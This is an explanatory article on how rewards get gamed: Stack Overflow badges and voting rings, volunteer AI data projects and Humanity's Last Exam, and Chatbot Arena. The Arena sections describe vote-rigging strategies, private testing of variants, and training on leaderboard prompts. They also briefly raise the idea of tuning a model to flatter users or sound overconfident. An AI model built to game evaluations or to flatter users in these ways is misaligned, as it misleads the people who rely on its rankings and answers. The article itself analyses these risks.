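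Users' behaviour after a reward ends can also suggest whether it motivated them. Users can earn reputation by suggesting edits only until they reach 2,000 points. Hoernle and colleagues found that average editing fell almost to zero once users passed that mark, even though they could then edit without approval, which should have made editing easier. The points therefore probably motivated much of the editing, though some users may have slowed down because they had reached a goal.

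### Editing in bulk

None of this shows whether the additional work was any good. Rollbacks give a rough measure of the quality of edits, since users can undo a bad change. In *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?*, Wang, Chen and Hassan (2018) examined 3,871,966 revision records from August 2008 to March 2017, covering about 2.4 million answers.

Users made many more revisions than usual on the days when they earned an editing badge. One user made 16 revisions on the day they earned the badge for 80 edits, and 80 revisions on the day they earned the badge for 500. A quarter of badge holders stopped revising after their first editing badge. Badge holders were 17 times as likely as other users to have days with unusually many revisions.

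These figures overstate the influence of badges. Phantom steering would make award days look busy even if nobody wanted the badge. Someone who has made 80 edits has had more chances to have a busy day than someone who has made two. Some people who stopped after their first badge would have stopped anyway.

Wang and colleagues found that a revision was more likely to be rolled back if its author had made unusually many that day. This finding about quality does not depend on who earned a badge or when. People also made more small text changes on such days. This fits the theory that people who want to raise a count choose the easiest work that qualifies, although a user who enjoys correcting spelling might do the same without a badge.

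Rollbacks were rare, about one for every 225 edits, so even a large relative increase would affect only a small share of revisions. Rollback counts also leave out pointless but harmless changes and errors that nobody noticed. Many errors may have gone unnoticed, because 91% of the revisions came from users with enough reputation to skip the review process. Wang and colleagues suggest counting only revisions that nobody has rolled back. That would discourage bad edits, but an editor could still earn the badge with 500 trivial edits, such as adding a comma.

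### Voting rings and other schemes

Reputation is harder to inflate alone because it requires other people's votes. For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues read 1,697 posts from forums where users discuss how the site works. Only 74 described a way of manipulating reputation, and the researchers sorted these into six types.

| Type | How it works | Purpose |
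|---|---|---|
| Voting ring | Friends, or one person with several accounts, vote for each other's posts | Reputation |
| Bounty gaming | An asker gives the bounty to a friend, or friends vote for a question because it carries a bounty | Reputation |
| Edit gaming | A user makes trivial edits, which earn 2 points each if accepted | Reputation |
| Badge hunting | A group votes a question down to −5 and a member's answer up to 20 | The Reversal badge, meant for a good answer to a bad question |
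| Revenge voting | A user votes against the posts of someone who has annoyed them | Harm to that person |
| Closing ring | A group flags someone's posts so that the site will close them | Harm to that person |

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues call all six types fraud, but a trivial edit may not break any rule and is better described as gaming. Voting rings were the most common type in their sample, but this may not reflect the site as a whole because the researchers found the posts by searching for "voting ring".

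Voting rings could also damage the site's content. In one case, dozens of accounts, apparently belonging to students at a single university, posted poor questions, answered them with mostly copied text and voted for these posts. A moderator wrote that another ring had been "propping up low-quality or incorrect content". Such votes would have misled readers who relied on them to choose an answer.

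The researchers also tried to find rings in public data. With one method, they looked for isolated groups whose members had answered each other's questions at least eight times, always within 24 hours. They found 111 users in 37 groups, and Stack Overflow had removed votes from 73% of them. The share was 7% in a comparison group of users whose reputation had risen faster than average.

The method therefore seems to find real collusion, but 73% is not a reliable rate of fraud. Stack Overflow sometimes removes votes because the voter asked to close their account, and two honest colleagues who help each other quickly would fit the pattern. In about a fifth of the groups, the site had not removed anyone's votes, either because those groups were innocent or because the site may have missed them.

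### Reviewers who approved everything

Reviewers could game review badges without help from others. On the site's discussion forum, users complained about reviewers who approved almost everything, often within seconds, to collect these badges. The complaints show that the problem existed, but not how many reviewers did this. Bad reviewers could also be hard to spot because most suggested edits may deserve approval.

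In 2013, Stack Overflow began mixing audit items into its review queues, using posts whose quality it believed was already known. Reviewers who failed too many audits lost access to the queues for 2 days, and repeated failures led to bans of 7 and then 30 days.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows why even a few audits can work. Suppose that 3 of every 60 reviews are audits with bad posts, and that two failures bring a ban. If a reviewer fails each audit with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of a ban is

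3e²(1 − e) + e³.

| Reviewer | Fails each audit (e) | Chance of a ban in 60 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% |
| Decides at random | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully but sometimes errs | 10% | 2.8% |

The site always catches a reviewer who approves everything and rarely bans a careful one, but the careful reviewer's 2.8% risk of a ban adds up. A careful reviewer who completes 960 reviews, nearly enough for the Steward badge, has a 37% chance of being banned at least once. The site would also need to include good posts in its audits, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything.

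Bad audit items make these errors more common. Reviewers complained that they had failed audits because the supposedly correct answer was wrong. One user quoted by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had seen questionable audits that used mediocre questions with many votes. Several of those questions had attracted votes because of a bounty. People who gamed reputation could therefore also corrupt the audits meant to catch careless reviewers.

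Some users also learned to recognise audits, for instance by opening the post's own page and seeing its real score. This was not always gaming, since a careful reviewer might open the page to understand the post. But a reviewer who recognises nine out of ten audits and approves everything else fails 10% of audits, so their chance of a ban is again 2.8%.

The audits can no longer distinguish this person from the careful reviewer. If the other 57 posts include ten bad ones, the careful reviewer approves about one of them, while the person who only looks for audits approves all ten. Adding more audits of the same kind would not help, because both reviewers would still fail them at the same rate.

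### Known answers for language-model raters

Companies use audit items for similar reasons when people rate language models. Liu and colleagues recommend items with highly certain answers, but these may not look like ordinary tasks. The right choice between two chatbot answers is most certain when one is plainly bad. If most real comparisons are close, raters may learn that an easy item is probably an audit.

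A company can make audits harder to recognise by including closer comparisons, but careful raters will then sometimes disagree with the official answer. If they disagree on 20% of audits, the rule that flags anyone who fails at least two of three audits would flag 10.4% of them. At 30%, it would flag 21.6%. It would also miss half of the raters who choose at random between the two answers. The rule punishes honest disagreement and gives raters a reason to guess what the company prefers.

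More audits and a more tolerant limit would separate the two groups better. If a company used 30 audits and flagged anyone who failed at least 11, it would catch about 95% of raters who choose at random and wrongly flag only 2.6% of careful raters who disagree with the official answer 20% of the time. But it would need ten times as many audits and would have to replace them often, since raters who work on the same project for months may remember them or warn each other.

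## AI data projects that pay in rank and authorship

Some AI projects have offered people points, public credit or co-authorship for writing training data or test questions. Some of these projects also gave prize money to a few contributors, while others paid no money at all. Three have published enough detail to show where a contributor's interests could diverge from the project's. The effect of the rewards is harder to judge because each project offered them to everyone.

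### Aya's score for quantity and quality

In Aya, a project led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, volunteers wrote training examples in languages that most datasets neglect. Each example pairs a prompt with a suitable answer. Contributors could write new examples, edit existing ones or rate other people's edits. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered and that the finished dataset holds 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

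The project offered several rewards:

- Contributors earned two points for a new example and up to three for rating and editing an existing one.
- Daily, weekly and overall leaderboards ranked contributors, who could also see the ranking for their own language. A bot on the project's chat server named each day's top ten.
- Contributors received certificates and Aya clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions.
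- The team praised contributors on social media and named the most active ones in the dataset's documentation.

Most of these rewards depended on volume, which can be a poor guide to usefulness. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, far past the 1,000 milestone, but none included an instruction. Each used a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. Singh and colleagues attributed this to inexperience with AI, so it was probably a misunderstanding rather than gaming.

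Halfway through the project, the team introduced a score that also took account of quality:

score = max(0, Q − 3)·E + A·C.

E is the number of examples a contributor edited, and Q is the average rating other contributors gave those edits, from 1 (much worse than before) to 5 (much better). C is the number of new examples the contributor wrote, and A is the share of votes on them that were positive.

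The two halves of the formula treat poor work differently. If other contributors rate everything, an edit rated 5 adds two points to the total for edits, and an edit rated 2 subtracts one. The second half counts approved new examples, so a bad one takes up its writer's time but doesn't lower the score.

| | Number | Peer verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful editor | 200 edits | Average rating 4.5 | 300 |
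| Hurried editor | 400 edits | Average rating 3.5 | 200 |
| Careful writer | 200 new examples | 90% approved | 180 |
| Hurried writer | 400 new examples | 50% approved | 200 |

In this illustration, hurrying lowers an editor's score but raises a writer's. New examples made up 68% of the finished dataset, so the weaker half of the formula, which scored writers, covered most of the work. The team also released all the new examples, so a thumbs-down lowered the writer's rank without removing the example from the data.

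### Longer answers and few reviewers

Contributions increased after the team introduced the score, and answers became noticeably longer. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the score, but they had no comparison group. Other changes during the project could also have raised output, such as adding Google sign-in, which brought in many new users.

Length is also an uncertain sign of quality. The guidelines urged contributors to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and the raters had read the same guidelines. Longer examples got better ratings, but the correlation was only 0.27, so length accounted for about 7% of the variation in approval. Some contributors may have written more useful answers while others padded theirs.

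In the team's main quality check, contributors approved about 81% of Aya's new examples, against about 50% of those from xP3, an older collection built by fitting existing datasets into templates. This suggests that examples fluent speakers write from scratch are better than templated ones. It doesn't show whether the leaderboard improved the new examples, since the speakers might have written equally good ones without it.

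Peer ratings also depend on having enough peers. The median language had 15 contributors, and in 12 languages the five most active people produced everything. Zulu and Sindhi each had one person who did all the writing and editing, so there may have been nobody else to rate their work. Reviewers could see who had made each edit, and they competed with those people on the same leaderboard. In a small group, this could lead to favours or harsh marking, though Singh and colleagues report neither.

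Rewards did not spread the work evenly across languages. Malagasy had the most examples, with 14,597, and Kurdish had 79. The organiser for Malagasy hoped to use the data in voice apps for speakers who can't read, a strong reason to contribute that has nothing to do with points. In Burmese, 35 volunteers had begun writing before fighting in Myanmar stopped their contributions.

The team could have tested the score by introducing it in a random half of the languages first. Reviewers could then have compared examples from the two halves without knowing which half each came from.

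### OpenAssistant's points and moderators

OpenAssistant, an earlier project to create open training data for chatbots, relied even more on volunteers' judgements of each other. More than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, about 5% of them machine-written, along with 461,292 quality ratings (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). Volunteers wrote both the user's and the chatbot's messages and ranked competing replies.

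Volunteers earned points for completing tasks and rose through levels and leaderboards. Writing a reply as the chatbot earned more points than writing an opening prompt because it took more work. A large share of the points came later from other volunteers, who could raise a writer's total by ranking the reply highly or lower it by marking the reply as spam. A writer could therefore lose points for a bad reply, but not for a bad new example in Aya.

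Even so, the volunteers wrote far more opening prompts than the project could use. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got beyond the first prompt, partly because a lottery chose which prompts would continue. The project needed the lottery because writing prompts was so popular, and the extra points for replies evidently did not persuade enough volunteers to write replies instead.

The guidelines asked volunteers to keep replies concise and told those ranking the replies not to judge by length, but the website's page for writing replies had a progress bar that encouraged longer messages. Volunteers who wanted to fill the bar had a reason to add text that the guidelines discouraged.

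Moderators had a separate list called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they received. It helped a small team find problem users quickly. If the list used totals, honest people who wrote a lot would also have ranked high.

Kilcher and colleagues report that a few "power users" contributed a significant share of the dataset. The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, so most probably completed far fewer. A leaderboard may encourage this concentration by giving people near the top a reason to continue, but large volunteer projects without one can be just as uneven.

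In a survey of 270 volunteers, 96% were glad they had contributed, and 62% found the tasks enjoyable. The team recruited these respondents, about 2% of all volunteers, through the project's chat server, where enthusiasts were most likely to see the invitation.

The published results don't isolate the effect of the points. Models trained on the data mostly did better on standard tests than their base models, which shows that the data were useful. But volunteers might have produced equally useful data without them, for the satisfaction of building an open alternative to ChatGPT.

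### Co-authorship for questions that models fail

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, a test for language models with questions from researchers and other specialists (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The public version has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors.

Anyone whose question was accepted could become a co-author of the paper. The organisers also awarded $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That left at least 1,950 of the public questions with co-authorship as their only formal reward. One accepted question was enough for co-authorship, so further questions could bring only prize money or personal satisfaction.

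Contributors first had to submit each question to several leading models. The question went on to human reviewers if the models could not give the official answer or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

The filter checks whether the models' answers match the contributor's. If the contributor is wrong and a model is right, the answers don't match, and the question passes as difficult. The mistake may be honest, but the rules give little reason to look for it, because a question advances when the models disagree with the contributor.

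Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 10% have a wrong official answer.

- Of the 900 sound questions, the models solve 80%. The remaining 180 pass.
- Of the 100 questions with a wrong answer, the models happen to give that same wrong answer to 5%. The remaining 95 pass.
- Of the 275 questions that pass, 95 have a wrong official answer, or about 35%.

The filter has more than tripled the error rate. More generally, if b is the share of submissions with a wrong answer, a is the share of sound questions that the models solve, and m is the share of wrong answers that they match, the error rate after the filter is

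b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)(1 − a)].

With m fixed at 5%, the results are as follows.

| Share of sound questions that models solve | Error rate if 5% of submissions are wrong | Error rate if 10% of submissions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 17% |
| 80% | 20% | 35% |
| 95% | 50% | 68% |

Better models make the problem worse because they remove more of the sound questions and leave nearly all the wrong ones. This is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting strongly on a proxy also selects for its errors.

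Human review can bring the error rate back down, but in the 1,000-question example, reviewers would have to catch 75 of the 95 wrong questions and keep every sound one just to return to the original 10%. Each question in the exam had one to three reviews in a first round, and organisers or trained experts approved the final selection in a second.

### How many answers are wrong?

FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for scientific research, published an audit of the exam in July 2025. It used human experts and its own AI tool to check answers, and concluded that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had official answers that conflicted with published research. FutureHouse partly blamed the review instructions, which did not require reviewers to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

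The organisers' own estimates are lower. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answers to about 15% of all the public questions. A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in response to FutureHouse's criticism, put the rate of disagreement at about 18%.

These figures measure somewhat different things, since an expert may disagree with a correct answer, and a paper may contradict an answer that later research supports. The gap between 18% and 29% could therefore come from different standards of evidence as well as different questions. Even the lowest figure matters for comparing strong models, because if 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score only about 85%.

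The high error rate does not prove that contributors were careless or dishonest. In the worked example, the share of questions with a wrong official answer rose from 10% to about 35%, even though nobody tried to game the filter. Contributors could also earn both co-authorship and prize money, and no comparison separates the effects of the two.

After releasing the exam, the organisers invited public corrections and later started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating. *HLE-Verified* (2026) systematically checked and revised the questions. It argues that users of the exam had tended to assume errors were too few and too evenly spread to invalidate comparisons between models.

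A future project could ask a second expert to answer each question without seeing the official answer, and grant authorship only if the two answers match. This would be slower and more expensive, and it would exclude some questions that only one specialist can answer. A cheaper option would be to use a second expert only when several models agree with each other and disagree with the contributor. The contributor's answer may be wrong in these cases, but the models may also share a misconception.

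### The case for relying on people's own motivation

Aya and OpenAssistant attracted thousands of unpaid contributors. Santy and colleagues argue that AI developers should rely more on non-monetary motivation. In their view, platforms that depend on pay gradually weaken people's interest in the work. Quality then falls, and the platforms respond with more payments and tighter controls, which weaken that interest further. Splitting work into tiny, repetitive tasks adds to the problem because people lose sight of the work's purpose.

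They support this partly with a classic experiment on preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children expected a reward for drawing, some received one unexpectedly, and others got nothing. Once the rewards stopped, the children who had expected one drew less in their free time than the others did. The drawings they had made for the reward were also judged slightly worse.

That result may not apply to many raters, because the children began with a strong interest in the activity, which someone comparing chatbot answers for a living may lack. In the experiment with malaria images, paying workers did not weaken the effect of a good cause. Pay can also let people do work they care about but could not afford to do for free.

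Much of Santy and colleagues' case rests on comparing paid platforms with Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source software, whose contributors were not randomly assigned. Wikipedia's editors choose subjects that interest them, and others correct their mistakes. A company that needs 10,000 comparisons of tax advice can't count on enough people wanting to make them. Many volunteer projects have also failed to attract enough contributors, but people remember the successful ones.

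The comparison also depends on what counts as quality. Santy and colleagues define it mainly as naturalness, or how closely the data reflect what people do without direction. By that standard, voluntary activity starts with an advantage. A developer who wants consistent judgements under detailed guidelines may need less natural data.

Volunteers wrote Aya's training examples, but the team paid professionals 30 Canadian dollars an hour to correct machine-translated test prompts in six languages. A second person checked each correction. The work was tedious and had to be completed in every language, which volunteers had not managed with the training data.

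Santy and colleagues accept some outside rewards. They suggest using small rewards to get people started, building data collection into games, and recognising contributors afterwards without having promised to. Such recognition, like the unannounced recognition in the data-entry experiment, would be hard to game only while it remained a surprise.

### Raters who hand the task to a language model

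Santy and colleagues see raters' use of language models as a symptom of lost motivation. They don't object to raters using a model to check grammar, but worry about those who let it do the whole task. A developer who pays for human judgement would then get another model's output without knowing it.

Using a language model seems to have become common in written tasks. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports a survey of people on an online platform for research participants, in which 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Some people may not have admitted it, so the true share could be higher. The figure includes any help, however small, and may not apply to ratings that take only a click.

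Motivation only partly explains why raters use language models, and rules and convenience evidently matter too. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of crowdworkers used a model for a summarising task. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder by measures such as disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half, although the workers had not become more interested in summarising.

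Unpaid contributors also submitted text written by models. OpenAssistant banned volunteers who pasted in text from ChatGPT and deleted their contributions. It also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", though Kilcher and colleagues accept that some generated text probably remained. These volunteers may have wanted the points, or they may have thought that ChatGPT's answers would help the project.

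A company could separate the effects of motive and opportunity by telling a random half of its raters what their work is for and blocking pasting for a random half of each group. If raters who were told the purpose used models less, even when they could easily paste, that would support Santy and colleagues' argument.

Ordinary audit items will not catch many of these raters, because a good model can answer most questions that have a clear correct answer. A company could instead choose items that models get wrong, the same filter Humanity's Last Exam used. But unless experts had independently checked the official answers, many of them could be wrong, and careful raters would fail those items.

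## Public model leaderboards

Aya and OpenAssistant ranked the volunteers who wrote their data. On public model leaderboards, volunteers instead judge AI models, and the developers compete for a high rank. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by volunteers' votes. It opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

### From votes to scores

Visitors to the Arena enter a prompt and compare two models' answers. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they can continue the conversation before voting and can mark both answers as bad. The site chooses the two models and shows their names only after the vote.

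The site converts each model's fitted value β from the Bradley–Terry model into a score:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10)·β.

Leaving ties aside, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

where the gap is A's score minus B's. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%.

The gaps between the top models are much smaller. In *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the top ten text models for 23–29 November scored between 1527 and 1501. With a gap of 26 points, voters would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time. Someone who tried both on a few dozen prompts probably couldn't tell which ranked higher.

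Chance also affects the scores. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. The leader in late November had 4,255 votes and a margin of error of 10 points, so its 7-point lead over the second model could easily be due to chance.

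The votes contain real information. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 240,000 of them and found good agreement with expert raters. But voters and experts can agree on which models are clearly better without settling the order of ten nearly equal ones.

### What voters and developers gain

Arena gives voters free access to leading models and some influence over the leaderboard. These rewards do not grow with the number of votes, so voters have little reason to inflate their counts the way some Stack Overflow reviewers inflated theirs. However, they have a reason to vote without reading the answers, because voting reveals which models wrote them. Such votes would be hard to audit, since most prompts have no agreed best answer.

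Voters also ask about what interests them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that software developers are overrepresented among voters. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company whose customers want help with insurance claims may learn little from such votes.

Developers gain publicity from ranking high on public leaderboards. ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 as first on LMArena's leaderboards. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by LMArena's scores.

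AI developers also gain data from the Arena. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt the site sends to that model, and a high rank brings more prompts because the site shows the highest-ranked models more often.

The top-ranked model can change within days. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Gemini model on 21 November. Companies might behave this way if first place is worth much more than second, as in one of the status contests that Immorlica and colleagues modelled. Singh and colleagues think a company probably couldn't lead twice in a week without testing several versions at once.

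### Private tests before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters models in the Arena, and the paper discloses this interest. The team began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

The Arena's published records leave out models that companies test privately before release. To find these models, researchers collected 5,864 comparisons on the site between January and March 2025, asking each anonymous model who had trained it. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from universities. A developer could test several variants privately and publish only the best score.

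The counts are approximate because a model's response about its origin may be wrong. For example, some of the Arena's own experimental systems responded that they were ChatGPT. The researchers also could not identify 14 models. Meta's count may have been unusually high because the company was about to release its Llama 4 models.

### How much the best of several variants gains

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in its summary of results that testing ten variants gains about 100 points. The best of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing the best therefore adds about 31 points. A gain of 100 points would need a standard deviation of about 65.

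In the paper's detailed description of its simulation, testing 20 variants gains only about 50 points. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Testing ten variants would then gain about 41 points. This description and the paper's larger figure cannot both apply to the same simulation.

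LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because the spread determines the result and the researchers had no access to the scores of other companies' private variants.

Whatever the spread, it has two sources. Some variants really are more popular with voters, and some are only lucky in the votes they happen to get. If the two are independent,

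(total spread)² = (real spread)² + (noise)².

The expected gain from choosing the best variant divides in the same proportions as the squared terms on the right. The table assumes ten variants with 3,000 votes each, which makes the noise 6.3 points.

| Real spread between variants | Apparent gain | Part that lasts | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
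| 65 | 100 | More than 99 | Less than 1 |

So if private testing did add 100 points, nearly all of the gain would come from finding a variant that voters really prefer. LMArena argues similarly and says that helping companies find their best models is good. It estimates that the temporary part of the gain, which comes from luck, is about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula gives about 14 points for 50 identical variants, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck adds.

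They disagree more about whether the lasting part is a problem. Suppose company A has variants that average 1200 points with a real spread of 20, while company B's average 1215. If A releases the best of ten and B enters one at random, A will usually rank higher. Its released model really is more popular than B's, so the ranking does not mislead people about these two products. But A ranks higher because it tested more variants, and B might have won if it had done the same.

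"Lasts" also means only that Arena voters would still prefer the model. If one variant is more charming and another makes fewer errors, choosing by Arena score may favour the more charming one. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam similarly favoured questions with wrong official answers.

### Two identical models, two scores

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

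The scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way. With such margins, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, as LMArena replied. But that gap put four places between the copies, so a small difference in rank may mean little.

In a second test, two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one variant. Both had been serious candidates for release. One pair can't show how widely other companies' variants differ.

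### Who gets the prompts

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. They also estimate that proprietary models received 61.4%, models with downloadable weights 29.7%, and fully open-source models 8.9%.

LMArena countered that, by its own statistics, the share for open models was 40.9%. The paper's two categories of open model add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is mostly about definitions. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, which would favour large companies even without any special treatment.

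The data could help a developer prepare, because many prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible advantage, the researchers trained three versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. A language model then judged their answers to 500 Arena prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model.

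| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The wins more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. The researchers see a risk of overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a test instead of a wider skill. But people may want chatbots to answer conversational prompts well, and a multiple-choice test would not measure that improvement. LMArena also points out that no people voted in this experiment, so it does not measure a gain on the actual leaderboard. In a better test, users outside the Arena would compare the three versions without knowing which was which.

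Retiring models can also distort the rankings. Of the 243 models in the study, 205 had almost stopped appearing, though the operators listed only 47 as retired. The share of non-English prompts had also risen from 24% to 44% in less than two years. A model that left early keeps a score from the old mix of prompts, even if it would do better or worse on the new one. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the order of the others.

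### The rules after the dispute

The operators denied favouring large companies. They said they had published their testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that they had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. Both accounts could be true, because a policy open to everyone still benefits companies with many variants to test, especially if smaller developers do not realise that they may test several too.

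LMArena promised to state this right explicitly and to mark retired models. It also planned to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had 2,000 new votes. It did not accept the researchers' main proposal to publish the score of every variant. They had also suggested limiting how many variants a developer could test at a time, for example to three.

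A developer can still test ten variants without getting the label. If ten identical variants each have 2,000 votes, the highest-scoring one will be rated about 12 points too high on average. In the table for late November 2026, 12 more points would have lifted the tenth model to third place. If the site pools old and new votes, the error falls to about 6 points after 2,000 more votes and about 2 points after 10,000 more, but by then the developer may have announced its rank.

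The Arena still distinguishes early scores from settled ones. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported in September that a new Gemini model had entered in eighth place with a score marked "preliminary", but did not say whether the label followed the 2025 rule.

One later model's scores suggest how large the correction might be. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported in October that Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 points on 4,892 votes. By late November it had 1520 points on 28,856 votes, and the newer votes alone would put it at roughly 1519. That 6-point fall is about what lucky selection could produce, but it is also within the first score's margin of error, and one model is weak evidence.

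### The Llama 4 model that people could not download

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with the high Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different version for download. Singh and colleagues cite the episode when they warn that nothing guaranteed that a model on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public.

This goes further than choosing the best of several variants, because people who downloaded Maverick did not get the model that earned the score. Meta's announcement did call the ranked version experimental, so Meta was not simply passing one model off as the other. Whether this counts as gaming or fraud depends on how clearly Meta had to disclose the difference. The leaderboard's operators later wrote that they had always published results only for publicly available models, but this policy did not prevent the confusion.

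Similar doubts arise when companies run tests themselves. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, describes a complaint about OpenAI's reported score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair software. Another researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, ran the test and got a much lower score. Reiter thinks that OpenAI might have been justified in changing the test's set-up, but that the changes made comparison with other systems meaningless.

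### Long answers and neat formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out, even if its content is no better. In 2024 the Arena's operators introduced a correction called style control, which accounts for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. They found that length had the largest effect. The correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

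P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ·(x_A − x_B)))).

Here x measures a feature of each answer, such as its length, and γ is how strongly that feature influences voters in general. The site can estimate γ separately from the models' quality because the model that usually writes shorter answers sometimes writes the longer one.

Suppose two models, A and B, give equally good answers, but A's are always longer and win 55% of the time. The ordinary formula would put A 35 points ahead, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. If votes across the site show the same preference for length, the corrected formula gives the two models equal scores.

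The correction may take credit away from models whose long answers are better because they cover more. It also adjusts only for the features that the site measures, so a developer who can no longer gain from bold type could still train a model to flatter users or sound more certain than it should.

In 2026 the Arena added a measure of factual accuracy that finds and verifies checkable claims, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. This could show whether a popular model is also accurate. It will be most useful as a check while companies are not competing for first place on it.

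### How many false votes would it take?

People can also try to manipulate the votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested this offline to avoid corrupting the real leaderboard, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Hundreds of additional votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The most efficient strategies included votes on matchups between other models, which also affect the favoured model's rank because the site estimates all scores together.

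The effect of dishonest votes depends on how many honest votes a model already has. If a model has won half of 5,000 votes, another 100 votes in its favour raise its score by about 7 points. With 50,000 honest votes, the same 100 add only 0.7 points. Newly released models are therefore the easiest to move, because they have the fewest votes. Fifth and tenth place were 6 points apart in late November 2026, so a 7-point gain could have lifted a model from tenth to fifth. Honest votes can matter as much. Huang, Shen and colleagues changed which model ranked first by removing a tiny share of existing votes.

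Singh and colleagues cite a study led by Yangsibo Huang in which hostile voters could recognise models from their answers at low cost, which weakens the protection that anonymity should give against such manipulation. They also worry that the Arena tells developers the code names of their private models. The site uses bot detection and limits votes from each internet address, but the vote-rigging study found that the defences it tested still needed improvement.

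None of this shows that a company has rigged its rank. The experiments show only what would be possible. Outsiders can't properly check for suspicious votes because the operators remove some of them before releasing the data.

### A leaderboard that sells to the companies it ranks

The Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders turned it into a company in 2025, and it raised $100 million that May at a reported value of $600 million, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback.

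LMArena (2026) reported in January that these sales had reached a rate of $30 million a year and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. The rate rose to $100 million a year by June. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Voting remains free, and voters receive no share of this income.

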